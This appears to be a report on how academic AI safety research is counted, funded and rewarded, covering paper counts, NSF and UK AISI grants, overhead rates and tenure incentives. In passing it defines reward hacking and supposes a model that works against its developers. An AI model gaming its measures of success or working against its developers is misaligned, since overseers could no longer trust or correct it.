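Roytburg and Miller counted papers from a similar set of conferences with a much broader definition. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords. They then asked a language model whether each remaining paper was mainly about either subject, which left 6,442 papers. Their safety keywords include "distributional shift", "explainability" and "validation", terms common throughout machine learning, and they defined safety for the model as making advanced systems robust, reliable and able to behave as intended.

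Silva and Oduro could match 4,317 of these papers with their own records, and the number that count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. Roytburg and Miller had labelled 1,882 of the matched papers as safety, but only 27.3 per cent of those, or about 514, are safety papers under the narrower definition. The rest cover reliability and explanation (about 583), ethics (about 181) or general machine learning with no safety focus (about 604). The last group includes papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense, such as those on reinforcement learning methods that avoid risky actions.

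A department whose papers followed the same pattern could count the same work as 100 safety papers under the first definition and 27 under the second. Counting reliability as safety would raise the second figure to 58. The 27 may be too high, since Silva and Oduro made this comparison using the first, more lenient stage of their sorting. The two teams agree much more about ethics, with Silva and Oduro applying that label to 81.1 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as ethics.

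An older count defined safety research even more broadly. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched scholarly databases for work published up to 2019 and found a significant increase in activity after 2015. Their searches covered explanation, privacy and fairness as well as subjects such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. The journal with the most papers on technical safety was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers had fuzzy systems, an older approach to reasoning with imprecise categories, as a keyword. Few people who now call themselves safety researchers would consider much of this work part of their field.

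Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They built a network of 4,564 authors with at least two of the papers each, linking those who had written together. Of the collaborations, 83.1 per cent stayed within either safety or ethics. After five steps from co-author to co-author, a safety researcher could reach only 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random.

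The two fields are separate, but the headline figure overstates the separation between them. Just over half of the 4,564 authors used keywords from both fields somewhere in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, and they conclude that a handful of people hold the fields together. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of that concentration arises because a few people write a great many papers, as would be true of almost any research field.

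Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at the content of papers instead of their authorship. They used a language model to score how far 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers engaged with the other field, and classified 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 59 papers attempted "critical bridging", the researchers' term for setting out the disagreements between the fields and looking for problems they could work on together. A high figure is not surprising, because most papers in any specialism engage little with neighbouring ones, but it does mean that a university with strong groups in both fields cannot assume that they read each other's work.

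### How much comes from universities

None of these counts separates university papers from company papers. The most useful source for that comparison is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The researchers used keywords and a language model to identify papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that also includes bias, privacy and security.

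Many AI papers have authors from several organisations, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half the paper and half its citations. With this adjustment, the six universities produced 438 safety papers and the five companies 255. Without it, the figures are 795 and 383.

Strauss and colleagues compare the adjusted counts of safety papers with 3,140 university papers and 1,272 company papers, which they label as all generative AI research. On those totals, safety makes up about 14 per cent of the universities' output and 20 per cent of the companies'. However, the totals appear to leave out the safety papers themselves. Adding them back gives 3,578 and 1,527, which match the totals that Strauss and colleagues report elsewhere, and lowers the shares to about 12 and 17 per cent. Their footnote gives 12 and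 16. By any of these calculations, the universities wrote more safety papers, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' published work.

The universities' 438 papers are 63 per cent of the two groups' combined total. A fuller count would probably raise the university share of published papers, because the five companies include the best-known developers of frontier models, whereas the six universities are all American and many others, including Oxford, Montréal and Tsinghua, are left out. The count also omits papers from non-profits such as Redwood Research, except those their staff wrote with people at the eleven institutions.

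Across all generative AI research, the companies' papers received 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, and the universities' received 78,858, an average of 22. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. When Strauss and colleagues allowed for subject, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being in the most-cited 1 per cent.

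The true gap may be larger still, because an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data. But citations measure attention, and researchers cite a company's paper when they use its model or training method, whether or not they think its safety work is good. The averages for OpenAI and Anthropic also rest on fewer than 65 papers each after the adjustment, so a few famous papers strongly affect them. Strauss and colleagues add that citations do not show originality, and that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies later refine.

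The two groups also differ in what they study. Companies' most influential safety work is on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias is much more prominent in universities. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for subjects that matter once a product is in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Papers on these subjects made up 6 per cent of the university papers and 4 per cent of the company papers. On misinformation, universities published 53 papers and companies published 8. Strauss and colleagues attribute the scarcity of this research to commercial incentives and, for outsiders, lack of access to data from deployed systems. A keyword search of abstracts is imprecise, but there is no obvious reason it would miss company papers more often than university ones.

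*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 openly available text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. For 69 of them (47.9 per cent), every author worked at a university or a non-profit. Another 45 had authors from both industry and academia, and 30 came entirely from industry. Stanford and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI each contributed to 15, Berkeley to 14 and Meta, the most active company, to 13. The review uses a broad definition of safety that includes social bias, and it does not separate universities from non-profits.

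The number of datasets university researchers publish is a poor guide to how much companies use them. Röttger and colleagues examined the release documents for 29 leading models that came out by the end of July 2024. Developers reported results on an open safety dataset for only 13 of the models. Of the 16 models with any reported safety test results, 11 were tested on private data that the developer did not disclose. The most popular open dataset, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, and developers often presented it as a measure of ability instead of safety.

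*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorts preprints from AI research as a whole by the authors' employers. Of 33,061 papers from 2024, 15,027 had only academic authors, 1,902 had only industry authors, 6,412 had both and 9,720 could not be assigned. Among those with known affiliations, 64 per cent were purely academic, 27 per cent were joint and 8 per cent came from industry alone, compared with 61, 31 and 8 per cent in 2022. By this measure, the universities' share had not fallen. Hand checks of the unassigned papers found a growing proportion of joint work in later years, so the 2024 figure for collaboration is probably too low.

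There is no good reason to assume that safety papers divide the same way, since companies devote a larger share of their published research to safety than universities do. Strauss's count stops in March 2025 and Röttger's in December 2024, so they miss most of 2025, when Silva and Oduro found more safety papers than in the previous five years combined. Nobody has yet shown how many of those 1,282 papers came from universities.

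### Work that the counts miss

Most of the counts cover conference papers, but much safety research is never published at a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to safety and that the newest work often appears first as preprints or blog posts, so they added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because many are early versions of conference papers and would be counted twice. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 28 had appeared only as preprints and four only as blog posts.

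Juric and colleagues complained in 2020 that much of the interesting work was in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which made people more likely to reinvent one another's ideas. They also mentioned that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided to keep most of its work private for security reasons.

Counts limited to conferences probably overstate universities' share of all safety research, because academics depend on conference papers more than researchers at non-profits do. Leaving out journals, as Silva and Oduro also do, lowers universities' counted share, because academics in law, philosophy and the social sciences publish there.

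Unpublished company research is harder to account for. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons companies withhold research, including commercial advantage, the risk of helping attackers and not wanting to write a paper. They therefore examined what companies have an incentive to study as well as what companies have published. Published papers are also easy to miss. An error in their code excluded some relevant papers from the first version of their count, and they had to issue a correction.

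Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which could mean the company had become more secretive or turned towards products. But their data also show declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington while the big conferences were accepting many more papers, so part of the drop may come from gaps in the database they used.

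New subjects also appear late in conference counts. Silva and Oduro left out 2026 because several conferences had not yet published their papers, so their figures exclude that year's work on the safety of AI agents. Papers from 2025 often describe experiments run in 2024 on models that companies have since replaced.

Above all, the counts do not measure quality. Silva and Oduro sorted papers using models that read only titles and abstracts, where authors describe their work as favourably as they can. Röttger and colleagues chose not to judge the quality of the datasets they reviewed, because the datasets serve different purposes. No one in any of these studies tried to reproduce the papers' results, so a paper proposing a defence counts the same whether or not the defence withstands the next attack.

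## Grants from governments, philanthropies and companies

Governments, philanthropic foundations and AI companies fund AI safety research in universities. They differ in which subjects they fund, how long the funding lasts and what they expect in return.

### From call to award

Most funders start with a call for proposals, which sets out the subject, the size of the grants and a deadline. The US National Science Foundation issued one specifically for AI safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), and planned to spend $20 million on it over two years. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

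NSF limited proposals to 15 pages. Applicants had to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and propose a way to test the claim. Larger projects also had to include an experiment on a working system. NSF ruled out proposals that increased safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which probably made most red-teaming, one of the field's most common subjects, ineligible.

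The first deadline for proposals was in May 2023. In October NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million, an average of just under $1 million each. Two or three institutions shared each of six awards. University administrators pay the students, buy the equipment and account for the money, while the professor reports on the research.

### What the university keeps

*Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, explains how universities calculate indirect costs, their share of a grant. Each university negotiates a rate with the government, and media reports put these rates between 30 and 70 per cent. The rate applies only to some of a project's costs, mainly pay, supplies, travel and the first $50,000 given to any partner institution. Tuition and equipment are exempt. At a rate of 50 per cent, the government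 adds 50 cents to each dollar of eligible costs, so the university's share of the whole award is at most a third.

Suppose a $1 million award pays only for doctoral students. Each student costs $45,000 a year in stipend and benefits, $10,000 in computing and travel, and $20,000 in tuition. These round numbers are illustrative, and real ones vary widely. The table compares a 50 per cent overhead rate with a foundation's cap of 15 per cent on the same costs.

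| Cost of one student for one year | 50% rate | 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend and benefits | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Computing and travel | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tuition (exempt from overhead) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Overhead | $27,500 | $8,250 |
| Total | $102,500 | $83,250 |
| Student-years from $1 million | 9.8 | 12.0 |

At a 50 per cent overhead rate, about $268,000 of the award goes to overhead, and the rest pays for just under two five-year doctorates. At 15 per cent, overhead is about $99,000, and the rest pays for two doctorates plus two more student-years. Real grants often also pay the professor for part of the summer. If that cost $100,000 over the life of the grant, the award would pay for about 8.3 student-years at the higher rate and 10.6 at the lower.

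The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offers terms close to the capped rate. Under its *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, grantees can claim a flat 20 per cent of their labour costs or submit their own calculation for officials to check. In the example above, a grant at the flat rate would pay for 11.9 student-years if it covered the same costs.

When a funder lowers its indirect cost rate, the university still has to heat the lab and process the paperwork, so it must find the difference elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could be harder for public and smaller universities, which often have less private money to fall back on. It also presents the argument that lower rates could free up money for more projects and push universities to run more efficiently.

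In 2025 four US agencies, including NSF, tried to cap indirect costs at 15 per cent for every university. NSF issued its policy in May, and a federal court struck it down in June. The agency suspended the policy but kept a clause in new awards that would have applied the cap if a later ruling allowed it. Congress then told NSF to keep using the rates universities had negotiated for 2024, and NSF (2026) withdrew the policy and the clause from 1 September 2026. The dispute may return, because the administration put the 15 per cent cap in its budget request for 2027 even though it dropped its court appeals, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

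### American grants in 2025 and 2026

The cap never took effect at NSF, but new grants became much scarcer. According to Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026), the combined budgets of newly awarded projects fell by more than a quarter in the 2025 fiscal year, to about $6 billion, although the agency had ostensibly spent everything Congress gave it. By June 2026, the total for the 2026 fiscal year was under $1 billion.

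Agencies can catch up on grants over the summer, but NSF did not fully do so. Zhang (2026) reported in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* that, with less than a month of the fiscal year left, the agency had issued over 40 per cent fewer research grants than in recent years. The Association of American Universities (AAU) found that the computing directorate, which ran the safety programme, had made 474 grants at one point in the 2026 fiscal year, against an average of 838 by the same point in 2021 to 2024. The AAU figures cover all of computing, so safety research may have done better or worse.

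Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The president asked for $3.96 billion for NSF, 55 per cent below the 2026 figure of $8.75 billion. A House committee proposed $7 billion, with a smaller cut of about 10 per cent to the account that pays for most research. Congress has voted to hold spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026), a briefing from Harvard's federal relations office.

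The same bill temporarily blocks proposed White House rules on federal grants. Harvard says these rules would give officials more power to cancel awards partway through and put political considerations above peer review. The risk of cancellation could matter to professors as much as the size of the budget, because they recruit students for about five years and need to know that the funding will last.

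The National Institute of Standards and Technology would also have its budget cut, by 54 per cent under the president's proposal and 30 per cent under the House committee's. With NSF, it funds the $20 million Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS). NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme had its last deadline in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would get more money under either proposal. If either passes, American academics may find it easier to get money for AI security than for other kinds of safety research.

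### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund solely for alignment research, in July 2025 with £15 million and opened it to researchers anywhere in the world. More funders then joined, and by February 2026 the total was over £27 million. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published by the British science ministry (DSIT), announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

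UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 of them, and 60 won grants, at most one in 13. Applying took much less work than writing an NSF proposal. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, first-stage applicants wrote no more than 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget.

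AISI judged these short applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team then spent about a month improving its plan with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor. A separate panel and a selection board made the final decision without the sponsor. Newcomers to alignment can learn a lot from this process, which also lets a government institute help shape a university project before the project has any money.

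The winners include economists and physicists as well as computer scientists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the economics of setting rules so that self-interested people behave well, to the control of AI systems. In part of the project, they study what happens when designers can choose what an AI system remembers or forgets, which has no close parallel with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might let researchers predict, and perhaps steer, what a model learns.

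A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for an AI system that separates fact from opinion in its training data and checks its own hypotheses. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI's rules require assessors to consider conflicts of interest, but the field is so small that the same people will often be advisers, reviewers and applicants.

The Alignment Project's terms suit an experienced team with a plan ready better than they suit a new doctoral student. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last four to six months if AISI itself funds them, and six to 24 months if the money comes from the wider group of funders. A grant can pay a doctoral student for work on the project, but not for a full four-year degree. AISI prefers projects to start within about two weeks of signing, though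 it would allow time for recruitment.

The average grant, £450,000, would be hard to spend in six months. A postdoctoral researcher might cost £70,000 a year with employer's contributions, or £84,000 with the flat overhead. At the higher figure, the grant would pay one researcher for more than five years, or ten or eleven researchers for six months. Many of the larger grants therefore probably run for longer, or go partly on equipment and software.

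AISI pays monthly in arrears, and only after the team has reported on its milestones. A large university can advance the money more easily than a small charity. If a project cannot finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back, unless the team has a good reason. They also end the agreement if the researcher moves to another university, which is a risk for someone still looking for a permanent job. The university owns any inventions, and the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use them.

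In February 2026 ministers promised a second round of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* that summer, but it is not going ahead as planned. Applications are closed, and staff describe a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely" on the project's website, though they expect to run other academic grant schemes. A professor who spent the spring preparing a proposal would have had to look elsewhere for funding. Government funders can usually offer larger sums than small donors, but a programme that runs once does little for a lab that needs to recruit a student every year.

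Canada supports academic alignment research partly through the Alignment Project. Its AI safety institute and the research organisation CIFAR both contribute to the fund, and CIFAR advertised the call to researchers. European universities could also apply. In the European Union, the European Research Council funds basic research on subjects that applicants choose, but safety researchers have to persuade reviewers who may not think the subject important.

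### Philanthropic money

A philanthropist can pick a person and pay for years of work, as Open Philanthropy did when it backed Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre despite rating its prospects at about even. Open Philanthropy has also given money through NSF, recommending $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a quarter of the programme's planned spending. NSF ran the competition, and its rules barred employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, from joining any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. This arrangement gave the donor access to NSF's reviewers and to professors who might never have applied to a foundation concerned about advanced AI, but the donor could not choose the projects.

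The Alignment Project's first funders included Schmidt Sciences, the research philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and smaller donors such as Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. AISI and the ministry announced a separate figure only for OpenAI's contribution, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million came from philanthropy.

The share of philanthropic safety money that reaches universities is also hard to determine. Some of it arrives indirectly, as Open Philanthropy's $5 million did. Professors compete with independent organisations for the same donors, and the Alignment Project accepts non-profits and companies as well as universities. An independent organisation can often start sooner because it need not wait for the next intake of doctoral students.

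The published timetables of philanthropic and government funders are fairly close, although philanthropists have a reputation for deciding faster. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that awards between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year, has four deadlines a year and aims to decide within eight weeks of each, according to its *Security Technologies for AI-Relevant Systems*. AISI planned to announce its Alignment Project decisions eight to ten weeks after the deadline. Its Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse, has a timetable of up to about ten weeks.

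Funders' published targets for decision times are often optimistic. The Alignment Project closed to applications on 10 September 2025, and the ministry announced the winners more than five months later, on 20 February 2026, although AISI may have told them earlier. NSF took about as long to make its first safety awards. Philanthropists' ability to talk to a promising researcher at any time, without a call for proposals, may be a more important advantage than speed.

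### Company money

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also fund the project, and Amazon provides some of the computing power. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence how AISI selects projects and only allows AISI to fund more of the projects that have already passed review.

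This seems to contradict AISI's guidance, which allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, but both could be true. OpenAI joined after the first round had closed, when AISI already had a pool of reviewed proposals. Anthropic and Amazon were members when the call opened, so the rule gave them a say from the start. Funders could also have influence without scoring anything, if applicants write their proposals to suit what they guess a company would like to see. A separate worry is that company money could affect what researchers find.

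OpenAI considers companies like itself well placed for research that needs the most capable models and a great deal of computing. It wants independent researchers to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit a company's plans, and to work on approaches that would still matter if today's methods stopped improving. The argument is reasonable, and several of the Alignment Project's grants fit it well. It also suits OpenAI, because a grant for theory doesn't give university researchers the access they need to test the company's own models.

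Companies also fund individual labs, as Mace AI does with its fellowship at the University of Virginia. This gives the company a much closer view of the work than contributing to a pooled fund would.

These terms suit different kinds of project. A professor with a four-year NSF grant can give a doctoral student time to try a method, abandon it and try another, though her proposal must include a method that researchers can test. With six months of AISI money, the same professor would do better to propose something she already partly knows how to do. A donor such as Open Philanthropy, if she can interest one, is better suited to an idea that might fail completely, because it can fund her rather than a list of milestones.

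### Relabelled research

Funders who offer money for "AI safety" risk paying for work that would have gone ahead anyway. Most professors already have a research programme, and the easiest way to win the money is to describe that programme in the funder's words. The amount of safety research then appears to grow, although the labs are doing the same work as before.

Most of the 11 projects that received the first awards from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems are in robotics, control engineering or reinforcement learning. Researchers at the University of Virginia are generating rare road situations to stress-test self-driving car software, and a team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley is studying power systems. Only two projects, one at Harvard and the other shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, are mainly about AI that generates text or other content.

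This is weak evidence of relabelling. Control engineers called their work "safety" long before this funding was available, and NSF had asked for research on robustness and reliability in settings such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles. Most of these projects are clearly safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. But NSF and Open Philanthropy used "safety" to mean different things. Open Philanthropy classed its $5 million as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, and only a few of the projects have much to do with those risks.

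The Alignment Project has borderline cases too. Silverstein had already helped develop the training method that she and Ganguli are testing at Stanford. They will examine whether it makes training faster and models better, and whether its predictability can steer a model away from misaligned solutions. If it improves training but can't prevent misalignment, a fund for alignment will have paid for a better way to train AI. But when AISI invited researchers who had never considered alignment, it hoped they would apply existing techniques to the new problem.

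Funders have tried to write rules against relabelling. NSF bans projects in which safety is a by-product of better performance, and, according to UK AISI's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without its money. The Challenge Fund's test is the right one, but only the applicant knows whether a project meets it, and the applicant has every reason to say that it does. AISI's research sponsors probably offer better protection, because a specialist who works on a plan for several weeks has a fair chance of noticing that safety appears only in the introduction.

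The other option is to fund named people and specific projects. A donor can read what someone wrote before the subject attracted funding and judge whether they would continue if the money ran out. Russell had been arguing publicly about the risks of advanced AI before Open Philanthropy funded his centre. This approach requires expert staff and favours researchers they already know. It also works only while there are enough such people. Russell had few if any peers in 2016, so a donor who wanted ten more centres would have had to persuade people to change subject.

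Open calls can bring researchers from other fields into AI safety, though some may relabel their existing work to win grants. A roboticist who wins a safety grant for familiar work still has to read some of the safety literature, and may recruit a student who takes it more seriously than she does. A funder could study how often this happens by comparing what its grantees published before and after their awards with the work of applicants who narrowly missed out. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it did not fund, and those applicants would make a small but useful comparison group.

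## Hiring, tenure and promotion

Grants pay for a professor's research and also help her keep her job. An American assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, although the political scientist Munger puts it at six to eight in *Saving Academics from Themselves*. Her colleagues judge her on papers, citations, grants and the opinions of senior researchers elsewhere, and these criteria suit some kinds of safety research much better than others.

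### From the job advertisement to the final vote

Candidates for an assistant professorship send a CV, statements about their research and teaching, and letters of recommendation. A committee of professors reads these and invites a few people to campus to give a talk and meet the department. Candidates in computing now have longer records than they used to. According to *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, a Computing Research Association (CRA) guide by Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), a third of new assistant professors in 2024 had done a postdoc, a temporary research job after the doctorate, up from 15 per cent in 2018. Someone who spent two years after her doctorate building testing software for a safety non-profit may therefore be competing with people who spent those years writing papers.

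Around the third year, the department reviews the papers the new professor has published since she arrived, her grant applications and her teaching, then decides whether to renew her contract. A project that takes four years to produce anything is already a problem at this review.

Before the final review she assembles a file of her publications, grants, teaching record and service, such as reviewing for conferences and sitting on committees. The department may have written rules. The University of Maine's *Computer Science Departmental Evaluation Criteria*, for example, cover teaching, research and service, and are the same for every faculty member. Research usually matters most at universities that train many doctoral students. Committees may ask about her influence outside academia, but Menking and colleagues write that academic careers depend largely on impact within it.

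The department then asks senior researchers at other institutions for letters that assess her work and compare her with others at the same stage. Amato and colleagues recommend four or five letters, because some universities now demand so many that writing them has become a burden on the whole field. Departments commonly request the letters in the summer before the review, so a paper that comes out in the sixth year may be too late to help.

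The tenured professors in her department read the file and the letters, then vote. The head of department adds a letter, and the case goes to a committee of professors from other subjects and then to the university's senior managers, who can overturn the vote. If the university refuses her tenure, she normally has a year to find another job.

Professors of history or chemistry on the university committee may not know how computer scientists publish. At Swarthmore, a liberal arts college, the department gives the college's committee a short guide from the Computing Research Association, according to Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*. The guide, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), explains that computing researchers publish mainly at selective conferences, some of which accept fewer than 20 per cent of submissions.

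British universities have no equivalent of this single decision. A new lecturer typically spends three to five years on probation, and her own university judges whether she has met the targets they agreed. If she has, she keeps an open-ended contract, though without the strong protection against redundancy that Parliament ended for new appointments in 1988. She applies for promotion separately, with no deadline, and keeps her job if she is turned down.

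Pressure to publish in Britain comes partly from the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps determine each university's funding. In its 2021 round, universities submitted an average of 2.5 pieces of work per researcher for a seven-year period, and a quarter of the score depended on effects outside academia. A safety study that changed a regulator's rules could therefore earn its department money. For many British researchers, the harder step is getting a lectureship after years on short contracts like those at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

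### Letters, audits and software

In *SoK*, an account of the young field of computer science and law, Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025) write that tenure cases are often harder to make in new and interdisciplinary fields. They advise department heads that both the field's prominent senior members and specialists from neighbouring disciplines can write letters. They also expect many candidates to have published in at least one leading venue in an established discipline.

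AI safety has few senior academics, such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who can write external letters for tenure and promotion cases. Departments usually avoid a candidate's co-authors and former supervisors, which in a small field can rule out most of the people who know the work best. Many other specialists work at companies and non-profits. Amato and colleagues urge universities to accept some letters from industry and government laboratories, which would let a department consult a safety researcher at Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. A professor who tests companies' models might reasonably worry about a letter from one of those companies.

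Some safety work is also hard to put into a tenure file. A forum post is not peer reviewed, so a committee has little reason to trust it unless a letter writer vouches for it. An audit, in which outsiders examine a company's model or safety practices, may be confidential. Amato and colleagues expect letter writers to have access to all of a candidate's scholarly work, but a professor cannot send them a confidential report.

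Committees can examine software, but they may not give it much credit. Amato and colleagues suggest looking at downloads and user numbers, then consulting experts. They warn that a program can be valuable and widely used without making a significant intellectual contribution. A tool that lets a hundred labs run the same safety test could fall into this category, even if it does more for the field than most papers. Benchmarks are in a better position because the CRA's short guide lists them among high-impact ways to share research, and a conference paper usually accompanies them.

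Some studies also cost far more than others for the same credit. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which argues for larger grants, estimates that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a tenure committee counts each as one publication, an assistant professor with a small budget has good reason to avoid the human study. This probably helps explain why so few of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted included a study of people.

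In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a report on research that combines neuroscience and AI, students and postdocs listed their field's weaknesses, including how ethics and safety contributions are evaluated in grant reviews and hiring decisions.

### How CSRankings counts papers

Rankings can reinforce these preferences. CSRankings, a website run by the computer scientist Emery Berger, ranks computer science departments by their professors' papers at selective conferences. Its areas include machine learning, computer security and robotics, but not AI safety or AI ethics.

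According to its *FAQ*, CSRankings counts only papers of at least six pages at the very top conferences in each area. A new area qualifies only if at least 50 of the most research-intensive American universities have published at its top conferences in the past ten years. CSRankings does not count papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *PNAS* because the database it uses does not index them.

The site gives each paper one point, divided equally among its authors. If a professor writes a paper with two students and a company researcher, her department gets a quarter of a point. The site then combines the areas by adding one to each area's total, multiplying the results and taking the nth root, where n is the number of areas. Suppose a department has 15 points in machine learning and none in security. Its score for the two areas is the square root of 16 × 1, or 4. Another point in machine learning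 raises the score to about 4.1, while one in security raises it to about 5.7.

A department that wants to climb the ranking should hire in listed areas where it is weak. A safety researcher who publishes at NeurIPS will count towards machine learning, so the ranking does little harm to people working on interpretability or red-teaming. But it gives a department no credit for someone whose best work appears in policy journals, government reports or audits.

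In *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017), a computer security researcher objected that work outside the listed conferences got "zero credit" and that the limit of three conferences per field seemed arbitrary. His example was NDSS, a security conference that the site did not then count as a top one. NDSS now appears on the site, separately from the three main security conferences. The site's maintainers argue that professors already aim for these venues and that the older US News ranking depends entirely on reputation surveys. They say their main audience is prospective graduate students. It is unclear how often tenure committees consult the site.

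### An illustrative choice between safe and risky work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant professor has six years before her tenure decision, and consider how the deadline affects her choice of project. She can write two modest safety papers a year, each worth one unit to the field, for a total of 12 units. Or she can spend all six years on one hard problem, such as containing a model that works against its developers. This project has a one-in-four chance of a major result worth 100 units and otherwise produces nothing, so its expected value is 25 units.

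Suppose a researcher is considering a long project with a 25 per cent chance of a major result. Her university gives tenure to 80 per cent of people with a steady record, 90 per cent of those with a major result and 10 per cent of those whose long project failed. Her chance of tenure with the long project is then (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1), or 30 per cent.

| | Steady papers | Long project |
|---|---|---|
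| Expected value to the field | 12 units | 25 units |
| Chance of a major result | 0% | 25% |
| Chance of tenure | 80% | 30% |

The long project is worth 13 more units to the field but lowers her chance of getting tenure by 50 percentage points. She should choose it only if she values tenure at less than 26 units (13 divided by 0.5), about a quarter of a major result. Most people who have trained for a decade to become professors probably value tenure more than that.

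Even a professor who cares only about the field may do more for it by starting with steady papers. Suppose that with tenure she could attempt three more long projects, worth 75 units in expectation, and without it she would leave research. Starting with steady papers is then worth 12 + (0.8 × 75) = 72 units, while starting with the long project is worth 25 + (0.3 × 75) = 47.5. Starting with the long project is better only if she expects her work after tenure to be worth less than 26 units. She might expect this if she thinks the most important decisions about AI will come within the next few years, since her work after tenure would come too late to influence them.

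Once she has tenure, her job no longer depends on the outcome, and she can simply compare 25 units with 12. She isn't completely free, because her students need publications and she needs results for her next grant application. Munger still considers tenure the most important protection for null results, which are findings that don't show the effect a study tested for. Null results can be useful in safety research, for example when a careful test finds no sign of an ability that people feared a model had.

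### What professors publish before and after tenure

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, comparing their publications in the five years before tenure with those in the five years after. Output rose steeply and typically peaked the year before tenure. It then stayed close to the peak in fields organised around laboratories and grants, including computer science, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science.

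After tenure, a smaller proportion of professors' papers were "hits", which Tripodi and colleagues defined as papers among the 5 per cent most cited in their subfield and year. More papers were novel, which they measured by whether a paper's references combined journals that researchers rarely cite together. About two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic within five years of tenure, and almost all kept working on at least one old one.

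If professors take bigger risks once their jobs are safe, we would expect roughly this pattern of more novelty and fewer hits, as in the example. But the sample contains only people who got tenure. It leaves out anyone who gambled on a long project, failed and left, which is the most likely result of the gamble in the example. Tenure committees also favour people who have already had a hit, so the hit rate before tenure would look high even if nobody changed their behaviour afterwards.

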